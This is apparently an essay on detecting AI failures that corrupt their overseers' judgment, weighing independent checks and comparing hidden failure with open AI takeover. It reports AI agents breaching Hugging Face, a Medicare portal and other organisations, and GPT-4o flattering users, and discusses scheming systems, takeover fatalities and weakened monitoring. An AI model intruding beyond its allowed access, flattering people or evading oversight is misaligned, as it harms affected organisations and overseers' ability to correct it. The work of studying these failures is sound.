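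Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios mentions this among disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have prompted Anthropic to start looking, but the timing doesn't establish that or show who first noticed the breaches.

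| Failure | Began | Developer recognised it | Lag for the developer | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | Public use and internal monitoring |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | Hugging Face saw the intrusion; OpenAI's investigation traced it |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | At most 54 days | OpenAI's review of old records |
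| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | At most about 4 months | Uncertain; Anthropic disclosed them |

Finding one failure can help people find others. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI made its automated monitors better at recognising the behaviour involved, then used them to search old records. Discovery made later reviews more sensitive, which is the opposite of the halving in the model. This depended on someone having kept the records and on the attack being too obvious to ignore.

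A change in how the laboratory's staff judge B would leave no comparable record, because there would be no break-in to trace. If the staff had stopped writing down one kind of behaviour, a search of their notes wouldn't find it. Someone who knew what to look for might still find it in the raw records of B's behaviour, if the laboratory had kept them.

The lags in the table also come only from failures that people eventually found, so they are a biased sample, and the bias can be large. In the model where sensitivity starts at 30% and keeps halving, half of all failures are never found, and the rest take 1.7 reviews on average. With a constant 30%, failures take 3.3 reviews on average. A laboratory that judged its reviewers by their average time to detection would therefore prefer the group whose sensitivity declines.

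### What one undamaged check adds

An independent check is a test whose result doesn't depend on the judgment that may have been corrupted. It can be useful even if it isn't very sensitive. In the example where the reviewer's sensitivity starts at 30% and halves after each review, about half of all failures are still hidden after ten reviews. If each review also included an independent check with a constant sensitivity of 10%, that share would fall to 18% after ten reviews and 6% after twenty. By the 25th review, the independent check alone would have found more failures than a reviewer whose sensitivity started at 80% and halved after each review.

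The most important question about a proposed check is whether the failure could have damaged it too. The checks below vary widely in how vulnerable they are to such damage, and each has drawbacks.

### Predictions and standards from before

People are poor judges of how much their opinions have changed, but they can compare their current opinions with what they wrote down earlier. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, used this method to study how people check an AI's answers. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions with two possible answers, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then saw GPT-4's answer, gave a new estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

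GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They ended up right about 74% of the time, so on average they would have done as well by accepting all its answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, seeing its answer made them more confident in that answer, and doing research increased their confidence further. One participant explained that nothing had specifically disputed the AI's answer. Someone who reasons this way treats a failed search for errors as confirmation, even if the search was unlikely to find any.

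The participants' research helped somewhat, since they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. The participants were not experts, and the model dates from 2023. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how much more confident they would have become by researching alone. But without the first estimates, nobody could have measured how far their opinions moved.

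The study also shows how advance predictions can restrain researchers. Half the participants received AI-written suggestions on what to look up. Before running the experiment, Recchia and colleagues registered three predictions that these suggestions would help, and none came true. In the first of two groups of recruits, people with the suggestions did significantly worse than those without. In the second, they did very slightly better. Someone who wanted the method to succeed could have found a reason to trust only the second group.

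Before A reviews anything, the laboratory's staff could record how often they expect it to raise an alarm. In the earlier Bayes example, an undamaged A would raise one for about one system in five, and a badly damaged A for about one in seventeen. The probability of ten reviews in a row without an alarm would be 11% for the undamaged A and 54% for the damaged one. Such a run would give the staff a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove damage, because even an undamaged A would raise no alarm about 60% of the time if all ten systems were sound.

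A can't alter a dated prediction on paper. But if the staff already rely on A when they write the prediction, it may reflect A's blind spots, and the same staff will later decide whether it came true. Recording predictions takes only a few hours. The main limit is that people can write predictions only about failures they have thought of.

A standard fixed in advance works similarly. If the laboratory's staff compared their current instructions for judging systems with a copy from before A arrived, they would notice that the category for unclassifiable records had disappeared. They might still decide that the old version was out of date, perhaps partly because A had persuaded them.

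The GPT-4o episode shows that a good standard isn't enough. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the company had no release test for it and no rule that let testers' doubts outweigh good results. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when A/B tests look good.

Fixed standards also prevent people from acting on what they have legitimately learned. A laboratory could reduce this drawback by applying any change only from the next model onwards and scoring systems by both the old and new standards for a few years. Staff could then see which decisions the change had affected. Scoring everything twice would take time, and the old standard would still not cover dangers that its writers hadn't foreseen.

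### Judges who have not used the system

A laboratory could keep a few qualified people away from A and have them examine B's records directly. These people wouldn't have learned their standard from A's summaries or lost any skill by relying on A. If their verdicts differed from the regular staff's, the laboratory would know which records to investigate.

Such people would be much slower than A, so they could read only a sample, which must be chosen at random and not by A. If a fault appears in 2% of B's records and a careful reader recognises it 60% of the time, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen records has about a 70% chance of catching it at least once. The chance would be far lower for a fault that appears once in 100,000 records.

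Keeping judges away from AI reduces their accuracy as well as taking more time. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, seeing GPT-4's answer and then doing research roughly tripled people's odds of answering correctly, compared with their first estimates. Judges without AI might miss faults they could find with it. It would therefore make sense to record their verdicts both before and after they use AI.

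This arrangement protects judges from A's particular habits, but not from other influences on their views of AI. Recchia and colleagues point out that evaluators may be inclined to believe a capable model before they hear its answer, because they expect it to be right and their institution wants good news. Judges who use other AI systems at home may have picked up similar habits from those systems. Unexposed judges would become harder to find each year, and anyone who avoided AI completely might not know enough about it to do the job.

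A laboratory should also be careful about treating good results from people and AI together as evidence that the people are checking the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2022 study in which people with an AI assistant answered difficult questions better than people or the AI alone. On the factual questions, people did best when they had not talked to the assistant, and the more they talked to it, the less often they were right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy improves the combined score, but people using it would not catch the AI's mistakes on questions they could not answer themselves.

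### Problems with known answers

A laboratory can also test A, or the staff working with A, on problems that others have already solved. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research finished after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model hasn't seen the result, so researchers can check whether it interprets the evidence correctly. They could also have the model continue a half-finished project from its notes and code, and compare its progress with the human team's.

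Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a test, similar to Carlsmith's string theory idea, in which non-experts work with an AI and experts judge how often the non-experts accepted bad answers. In another exercise, one team would use an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team would use AI to look for them. If safety researchers missed fairly simple errors in this exercise, nobody could expect them to find subtle ones in an AI's real research.

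These checks can remain independent of A, because the correct answers come from people who didn't use it. They are less reliable if the answers have leaked into A's training data, or if A helped to choose the problems. The supply of problems is also limited, because a model whose data ends in January can be tested in October on only nine months of research. Older models can be tested on more problems, but their results may not apply to A.

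A perfect score on a few problems is weak evidence that A judges reliably. If A judged 30 independent problems correctly, its error rate on similar problems could still be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. The score is also weak evidence about B unless the problems resemble the decision the laboratory has to make.

In safety research, the supposedly known answers may also be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues warn that most alignment research could be mistaken at any given time without anyone being able to tell. A laboratory would do better to take some of its test problems from fields with more certain answers, such as physics, even though these are less like its own problem.

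Another of their proposals would make a large body of research easier for people to check. One AI would produce a few new studies meant to capture what the whole collection had established, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. The accuracy of its predictions would be the condensed version's score. Reviewers would have far less to read, but the score would only measure agreement with the original research, so an error that ran through all of it would survive in the condensed version.

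### Outsiders inside the laboratory

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Such evaluators could see early warnings, like the ones OpenAI missed in May and June, before an attack rather than after it.

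The independence of outside investigators depends on what they are allowed to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the sightings in late May, the alarm on 27 June, the response on 5 July and the Medicare incident. An investigation with those limits could show how the agents behaved during the attack, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them earlier.

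Evaluators can also become less independent over time. If they sit with the staff, read A's summaries and use A to search the records, they will gradually learn the same idea of "safe" as the staff. They may also hesitate to offend a company that controls their access. Replacing the evaluators regularly would help with both problems, but each new group would need months to understand how the laboratory works.

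They also need tools that don't depend on the developer. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the data because it looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face didn't yet know that OpenAI's AI was responsible. If it had relied on OpenAI's models, it would have unknowingly used the same company's AI to investigate the attack.

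Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access, because each additional person could leak trade secrets, users' data or the model itself. But if the company decides which records are too sensitive to show, a mistaken belief about what matters could shape that decision. It would be safer to let evaluators choose the period and the raw records, under strict confidentiality. They would also need a way to report serious problems outside the company, because reporting them only to the people who approved B may not shorten the lag at all.

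### Deferring to the weakest sufficient system

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt recommends that people who hand safety work to AI choose systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. He would normally avoid systems qualitatively smarter than top human experts. He argues that weaker systems are less likely to be scheming, are easier to oversee on any given task, and would have a harder time seizing power if something went wrong. However, he isn't hopeful about recovering from a handoff to scheming systems.

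One objection is that weaker systems would work too slowly. Greenblatt replies that even these systems might run more than 30 times faster than people, and that human preparation would take up most of the time anyway. For example, if people needed three months to make the handoff safe, and the AI systems then had to do work that would take people 20 months, systems 20 times faster than people would finish in a month, for a total of four months. Systems 500 times faster would finish in little more than a day, but the total would still be about three months.

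A serious difficulty with the recommendation is that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do the safety work. The work might require learning from little data as well as top human experts do. An AI that could do this could also learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, so the weakest sufficient system might already be much more capable than people. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that safety work doesn't require this much learning ability. He also worries that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep building stronger systems while putting off deciding how to hand anything over safely.

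Choosing a weaker system could make the other checks more sensitive, because people would understand more of the work they sampled, but it isn't an independent check. If A designed the tests that decide which system is "sufficient", the laboratory might choose one that shares A's faults. A less capable system can also weaken its evaluators' judgment. GPT-4o was far too weak for the work Greenblatt has in mind, yet its approval from users outweighed the doubts of OpenAI's own testers.

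## Weighing undetected failure against visible catastrophe

Two people who disagree about whether a self-concealing AI failure is worse than an open takeover may be answering different questions. "Worse" can mean that a failure would do more damage, deserves more effort now, or leaves people less evidence to act on. For example, a homeowner may think a house fire would do more damage than a slow leak inside a wall, yet spend her next £200 on looking for leaks because she already has smoke alarms in every room. She may also have less evidence of a leak, since she can see her old wiring but not the inside of the wall.

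### What each outcome would cost

A catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. It describes four classes of such risks. They depend on "technological maturity", roughly the point at which a civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could ever have:

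- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a dismal way that nobody can put right
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them for ever

A disaster belongs in these classes whether or not anyone notices it. An AI takeover could end in extinction, or in flawed realisation if the AI systems kept people alive but used the technology for worthless ends. A society with damaged judgment could also end in flawed realisation if it had every machine it wanted but didn't know what it had missed. But the loss has to be permanent. If a laboratory wrongly approves a successor, finds out five years later and can still undo the harm, the mistake is serious but not existential.

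In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world where civilisation survives but can never escape a form with little or no value. According to the dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord divides these worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia. The entry's example is a society whose rules require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and to help kill anyone who breaks a rule. All the citizens hate it, but none dares to stop first. An enforced dystopia, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, suits some people and oppresses the rest.

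A desired dystopia is one that most of its people want. In one of Bostrom's examples, people gradually hand their work to AI systems or digital copies of minds until nothing conscious is left. The society appears to thrive and its members insist their lives are worth living, but there is nobody for whom life could go well or badly. A failure that people endorse would most resemble a desired dystopia, while an open takeover would most resemble an enforced one.

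Which worlds count as dystopias depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian might call a world dystopian even if everyone in it lived forever, and lived as well as the most privileged people do now, because far more happiness was possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not object to the world without consciousness.

People may already be living with a hidden failure of this kind. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible. He argues that nearly every past society committed such wrongs while thinking well of itself. The Romans prided themselves on abolishing human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. It is very unlikely that the present generation is the first to get everything right.

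Williams also argues from the number of ways a society can go wrong. Suppose a society is 95% confident that it is not making a catastrophic mistake about abortion, and equally confident about prisons, world poverty and twelve other independent issues. The chance that it is right about all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so it should think there is about a 54% chance that at least one of its practices is catastrophically wrong.

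The assumption of independence matters if one AI adviser has shaped all fifteen opinions. In the extreme case, where the opinions are all right or all wrong together, the chance of no mistake rises to 95%, but there is a 5% chance of fifteen catastrophes at once. Williams also assumes that people can be wrong about morality even when their whole society agrees with them. Readers who reject that assumption will be less worried by his argument and by the idea of an endorsed failure.

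### Good futures that could have been better

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a future that pleases everyone could miss most of its possible value. On their scale, extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible" future, one that humanity would match or beat only about one time in 10,000, is worth 1. A future worth 0.3 is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

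Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. This world could still contain an enormous wrong that its people don't notice. For example, they might own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them much worse than they should. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people could convince themselves that such minds are mere tools, partly because they had trained their AI advisers to share this bias. People could also engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre lives.

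One flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. Suppose a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth. The average score is 0.74, but the product is about 0.07. If people noticed the low score and raised it to 0.9, the product would rise to about 0.59. But if their judgment of that factor had failed, they would see the four high scores and think they had nearly reached the best possible future.

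If a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each taking a random value between 0 and 1, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 3%, and only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. The result of this toy model depends on the number of factors, and with ten the average falls to about 0.1%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that the model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because its factors can never be negative.

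The argument relies heavily on how much humanity could achieve. On the "linear" views that Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss, value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. Humanity could possibly reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is also better than the certainty of common-sense utopia.

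Many readers will take that last result as a reason to reject linear views. One alternative view caps how much value humanity can add. But if that view counts good and bad things separately, spending even a tiny share of resources on bad things can spoil a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow and rather implausible set of views makes a mostly great future easy to reach.

*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future that scores low on this scale, such as one part in 100,000 of the best possible value, as barren or hollow, since it could still be wonderful for the people in it. They would have missed something much better, which is a different kind of loss from being murdered or enslaved.

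### Deaths and coercion

An AI takeover could kill billions of people. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, which they present as avoidable possibilities rather than forecasts. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, about half of the people alive would die on average, or about four billion out of eight billion. He puts the chance of extinction in that case at about 25%, but he calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

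The largest part of Greenblatt's estimate, about 30% of people on average, comes from industry that the AI systems would build after winning. They might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a side effect. The takeover itself could also kill many people, either because killing helped the AI systems win or because earlier attempts failed destructively. He puts this at about 25% of people, assuming that industry doesn't cause extinction. He thinks AI systems that actively want to kill people would add only a small amount.

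He doesn't expect everyone to die, because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' industry by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI system might therefore spare people if it cared about them even slightly or expected somebody else to reward it for doing so. One reader put the chance of even that much motivation at no more than 10–15%, reasoning that if developers had managed to make an AI care about humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over.

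Greenblatt also counts as dead anyone whom AI systems change, without informed consent, into an extremely different person. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, which would also be the most extreme form of endorsed failure. It isn't clear whether he would count the victims as dead if an AI system produced the same approval through twenty years of filtered news.

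How much these deaths matter compared with 20 billion empty galaxies depends partly on who counts. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, so those who will never exist lose nothing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this view and considers only people who already exist. On this view, the deaths of four billion of them are far worse than any number of empty galaxies.

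But the risk of takeover may be acceptable even if we care only about existing people. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a fuller ethics.

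Adding up years of life also leaves out the wrong of killing. Suppose a takeover killed 95 people out of every 100, who lost 40 years each, and gave the other five 1,000 extra years each. The total would be 5,000 years gained and 3,800 lost, but hardly anyone would accept the exchange. Killing people, seizing power over them or deliberately manipulating them wrongs them even if others gain more. This objection to adding up years applies little to an accidental failure like A's, in which nobody meant to mislead the staff.

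A takeover might not destroy everything of value in the long run. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that the result depends on the values of whoever takes over. Training might fail to make an AI system accept human control but still give it fairly good aims. Such a system could waste much of the future and still create a great deal that people would value. A human who seized power might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. He acknowledges, though, that future training will reward systems mostly for getting tasks done, which could leave them with aims worth little to anyone.

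On most moral views, an open takeover is worse than a hidden failure that never leads to one. A takeover would probably deprive humanity of much of its long-term future and kill or subjugate the people alive at the time, while the hidden failure might do only the first. The linear views can reverse this ranking, because on them the deaths of everyone now alive are negligible compared with a small change in how well later beings use the galaxies. A hidden failure can also be worse if it permanently conceals great suffering, such as that of billions of mistreated digital minds.

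### Which risk deserves the effort

People may do more good by working on the less terrible outcome if it is likelier or if they are worse at preventing it. In an illustrative comparison, let 100 units be the difference between extinction and a very good future. Open takeover and hidden failure each have a 10% chance of beginning. People stop half of the attempted takeovers, and a successful one costs 90 units. They catch one in five hidden failures in time, and each of the others costs L units. Caught failures cost nothing. The expected losses are:

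Takeover: 0.1 × 0.5 × 90 = 4.5

Hidden failure: 0.1 × 0.8 × L = 0.08L

These are equal if L is about 56. If L is 60, a successful takeover is worse than an uncaught hidden failure, by 90 units to 60, but hidden failure has the greater expected loss, at 4.8 units to 4.5. The result shifts considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Expected loss from takeover | Expected loss from hidden failure | L at which they are equal |
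|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.08L | 56 |
| People catch no hidden failures | 4.5 | 0.1L | 45 |
| People catch half of hidden failures | 4.5 | 0.05L | 90 |
| People catch 80% of hidden failures | 4.5 | 0.02L | 225 |
| People later recover 30% of the loss from uncaught hidden failures | 4.5 | 0.056L | 80 |
| People later recover 20% of the loss from takeovers | 3.6 | 0.08L | 45 |
| People stop 90% of takeovers | 0.9 | 0.08L | 11 |

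If people catch 80% of hidden failures, L would have to be 225, which is more than the difference between a very good future and extinction. Only a future much worse than extinction could involve that large a loss. But if people become good at stopping takeovers and stay bad at noticing hidden failures, a hidden failure with a loss of only 12 units is the greater risk.

Partial recovery matters about as much as the catch rate. A society that discovers the failure after thirty years may still restore its elections or free its digital minds, though it can't undo those thirty years. For a takeover by force, 20% is probably too high, because the reasons *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives for returning power mostly apply to AI systems that were given power by people.

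A hidden failure can also help cause a takeover, but the example treats the two risks as separate. Suppose an uncaught hidden failure causes a loss of 30 units if it goes no further and 90 if it leads to a successful takeover. L then reaches 56 if about 44% of uncaught failures lead to one. Someone who thinks open takeover is by far the worst outcome could therefore put most of their effort into preventing hidden failures.

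Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%, because a takeover would be well worth preventing in either case. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeover at all, but the size of the loss matters more to someone choosing between two risks. If a successful takeover causes a loss of 60 units instead of 90, the break-even value of L falls from 56 to 37.5.

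The next pound may do more good against the problem with the smaller expected loss, if that problem is easier to reduce. Suppose a government can pay for work that raises the share of takeovers stopped from 50% to 52%. This would reduce the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.02 × 90, or 0.18 units. For the same money, it could raise the share of hidden failures caught from 20% to 25%. If L is 40, this would reduce the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.05 × 40, or 0.2 units. The money would then do slightly more good against hidden failure, even though takeover is the worse outcome and has the greater expected loss. If the same money raised the catch rate only to 22%, the reduction would be 0.08 units, and stopping takeovers would be the better use of it.

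Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar choice between raising the chance that humanity survives this century and improving its future if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as valuable as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8%. Guaranteeing survival would raise it only to 10%, but doubling the value of surviving futures would raise it to 16%.

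People may not know how to double the future's value, though, and *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* reports that MacAskill considers this uncertainty the strongest argument against his view. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for one vision of the ideal society. Any such state would need sound judgment, and protecting that judgment is a more definite task than improving the far future in general. A laboratory can at least test whether its staff still recognise planted faults. Some protective measures, such as keeping raw records and letting outsiders read them, would also help people stop takeovers.

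### Acting on little evidence

People who rely on known cases could easily underestimate how common hidden failures are. If the original example applied to a thousand societies, and none suffered both failures, a hundred would face an attempted takeover. All of them would eventually know it, though half would find out too late. Another hundred would suffer a hidden failure, but only 20 would know. A historian who counted the known cases would conclude that attempted takeovers were five times as common as hidden failures, when the two were equally common.

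Takeover doesn't always leave more evidence than a hidden failure when people need it. An AI system that pretends to be obedient may leave almost none until it has taken over, while a laboratory with good records might find a hidden failure early. A lack of evidence makes people's estimates less reliable, so they may be too high or too low, but it doesn't make an outcome worse or more likely.

A sceptic may object that a failure nobody could ever detect can't guide action. If the world would look the same with and without it, people could never know whether it had happened or whether they had prevented it. One could also invent any number of undetectable disasters, many of which would call for opposite responses. AI systems might be secretly corrupting everyone who uses them, or secretly curing them of errors that would otherwise ruin civilisation.

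This objection works against failures that are undetectable in principle, meaning that no observation could ever bear on whether they have happened or what makes them more likely. There would then be no reason to think that any action would help more than its opposite. But few real worries are like this, and even Bostrom's society without consciousness may not be. Asking its members would be useless, because they would insist that they were conscious whether or not they were. Still, a theory of consciousness tested on human brains might give some indirect evidence about machines, which people could consider before handing their work over to them.

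Other failures are hidden only from the evaluator they have corrupted. The laboratory's staff may never notice what A's summaries leave out, but a visitor who reads the raw records might. The laboratory can decide now whether to pay for such a visit, and the risk of a hidden failure affects that decision. In the example, the chance that a hidden failure occurs and the staff miss it is 8%. If L is 40 and the visitor would catch a quarter of the failures the staff miss, the visit saves 0.08 × 0.25 × 40, or 0.8 units on average. The laboratory should pay for the visit if it costs less than 0.8 units.

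Yet the visitor would find nothing new 98 times out of 100. If twenty laboratories each paid for a visit, the chance that none of the visitors found anything new would be about 67%. The laboratories might then cancel the visits as a waste of money, even though each visit had an expected value of 0.8 units.

The laboratory doesn't need to know which fault the visitor will find, and Williams makes the same point about moral catastrophe. Preparing separately for each possible wrong takes a lot of resources and is often impossible, because many issues can go wrong in opposite ways. A country might be fighting too many foreign wars, for example, or wrongly failing to rescue people from tyrants. But any catastrophe would end sooner if people were better at recognising their mistakes and more able to change course. Williams therefore recommends faster intellectual progress and a flexible society,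 with savings to pay for whatever changes prove necessary.

Williams thinks this could justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, including lower living standards and less privacy. That goes further than the argument requires, and he accepts that extreme measures might be mistakes that later generations have to reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society could do great harm by becoming too anxious about moral error. Having an outside reader in a laboratory requires much less sacrifice than a war and doesn't take away anyone's freedom.

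Some failures can be detected only before they happen, because afterward nobody is left whose judgment could reveal them. Williams describes a man who is gradually becoming mentally ill and has thoughts of killing people. He can see that he will eventually commit murder unless he gets psychiatric help. He would break no moral rule today by going shopping instead, but by the time he is dangerous he may no longer want help. He should get it now, while he can still see why he needs it.

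A society can be in the same position before it hands decisions to AI systems. If it expects to approve of the result whatever happens, it should decide in advance what would count as failure, who will check and how to reverse the decision. Williams warns against irreversible decisions with the example of the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. It would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and blocked further amendments on the subject. The states didn't ratify it. If they had, the federal government would have had no constitutional way to abolish slavery, even after later Americans recognised it as a catastrophe. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they might have been wrong.

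He suggests giving laws an expiry date, so that they lapse unless people who have lived under them renew them. This would work well against a bad tax, but in the country with filtered news, the original law would also have to require approval from people the system had not influenced.

A society should still have some evidence that a suspected failure is possible before spending much to prevent it. There is some evidence that AI can weaken people's checking, such as the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show lasting damage to anyone's judgment, but it gives this worry support that the invented disasters lack, and it suggests what to test next.

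### Whether hiding makes the harm worse

Two hypothetical towns drink equally polluted water for thirty years, and the same number of people fall ill in each. Everybody in the first town knows about the pollution but has no other water, while nobody in the second town knows about it. The physical harm is identical, so any remaining difference between the two cases must come from the ignorance.

Philosophers would disagree about that difference. If wellbeing consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, the second town may be better off, because its people don't spend thirty years afraid. They have lost something besides their health if knowledge is good in itself, or if wellbeing means getting what one wants, since they would have wanted to know. The illness seems likely to matter more than any of these differences.

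The second town would usually suffer more in practice, because its people wouldn't look for clean water. When some became available, only the first town would switch. Similarly, a flaw in A that does one unit of harm a year does 3 units if the laboratory notices it after three years, but 60 if it stays hidden for sixty, which exceeds the break-even value of 56 in the example. If twenty laboratories use A, the total harm reaches 60 units in three years. If the damage to judgment also stops one laboratory from correcting a second, equally harmful flaw, the harm at that laboratory reaches 60 units in thirty years.

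Concealment therefore makes a failure worse mainly by letting it last longer, spread further and keep other mistakes from being corrected. The argument from lost correction depends on the last of these effects, but an estimate of L should already include all three. Adding a penalty because the failure was hidden would count the same harm twice. Deliberate deception is an exception, since it wrongs people even if it does them little harm and they soon find out.
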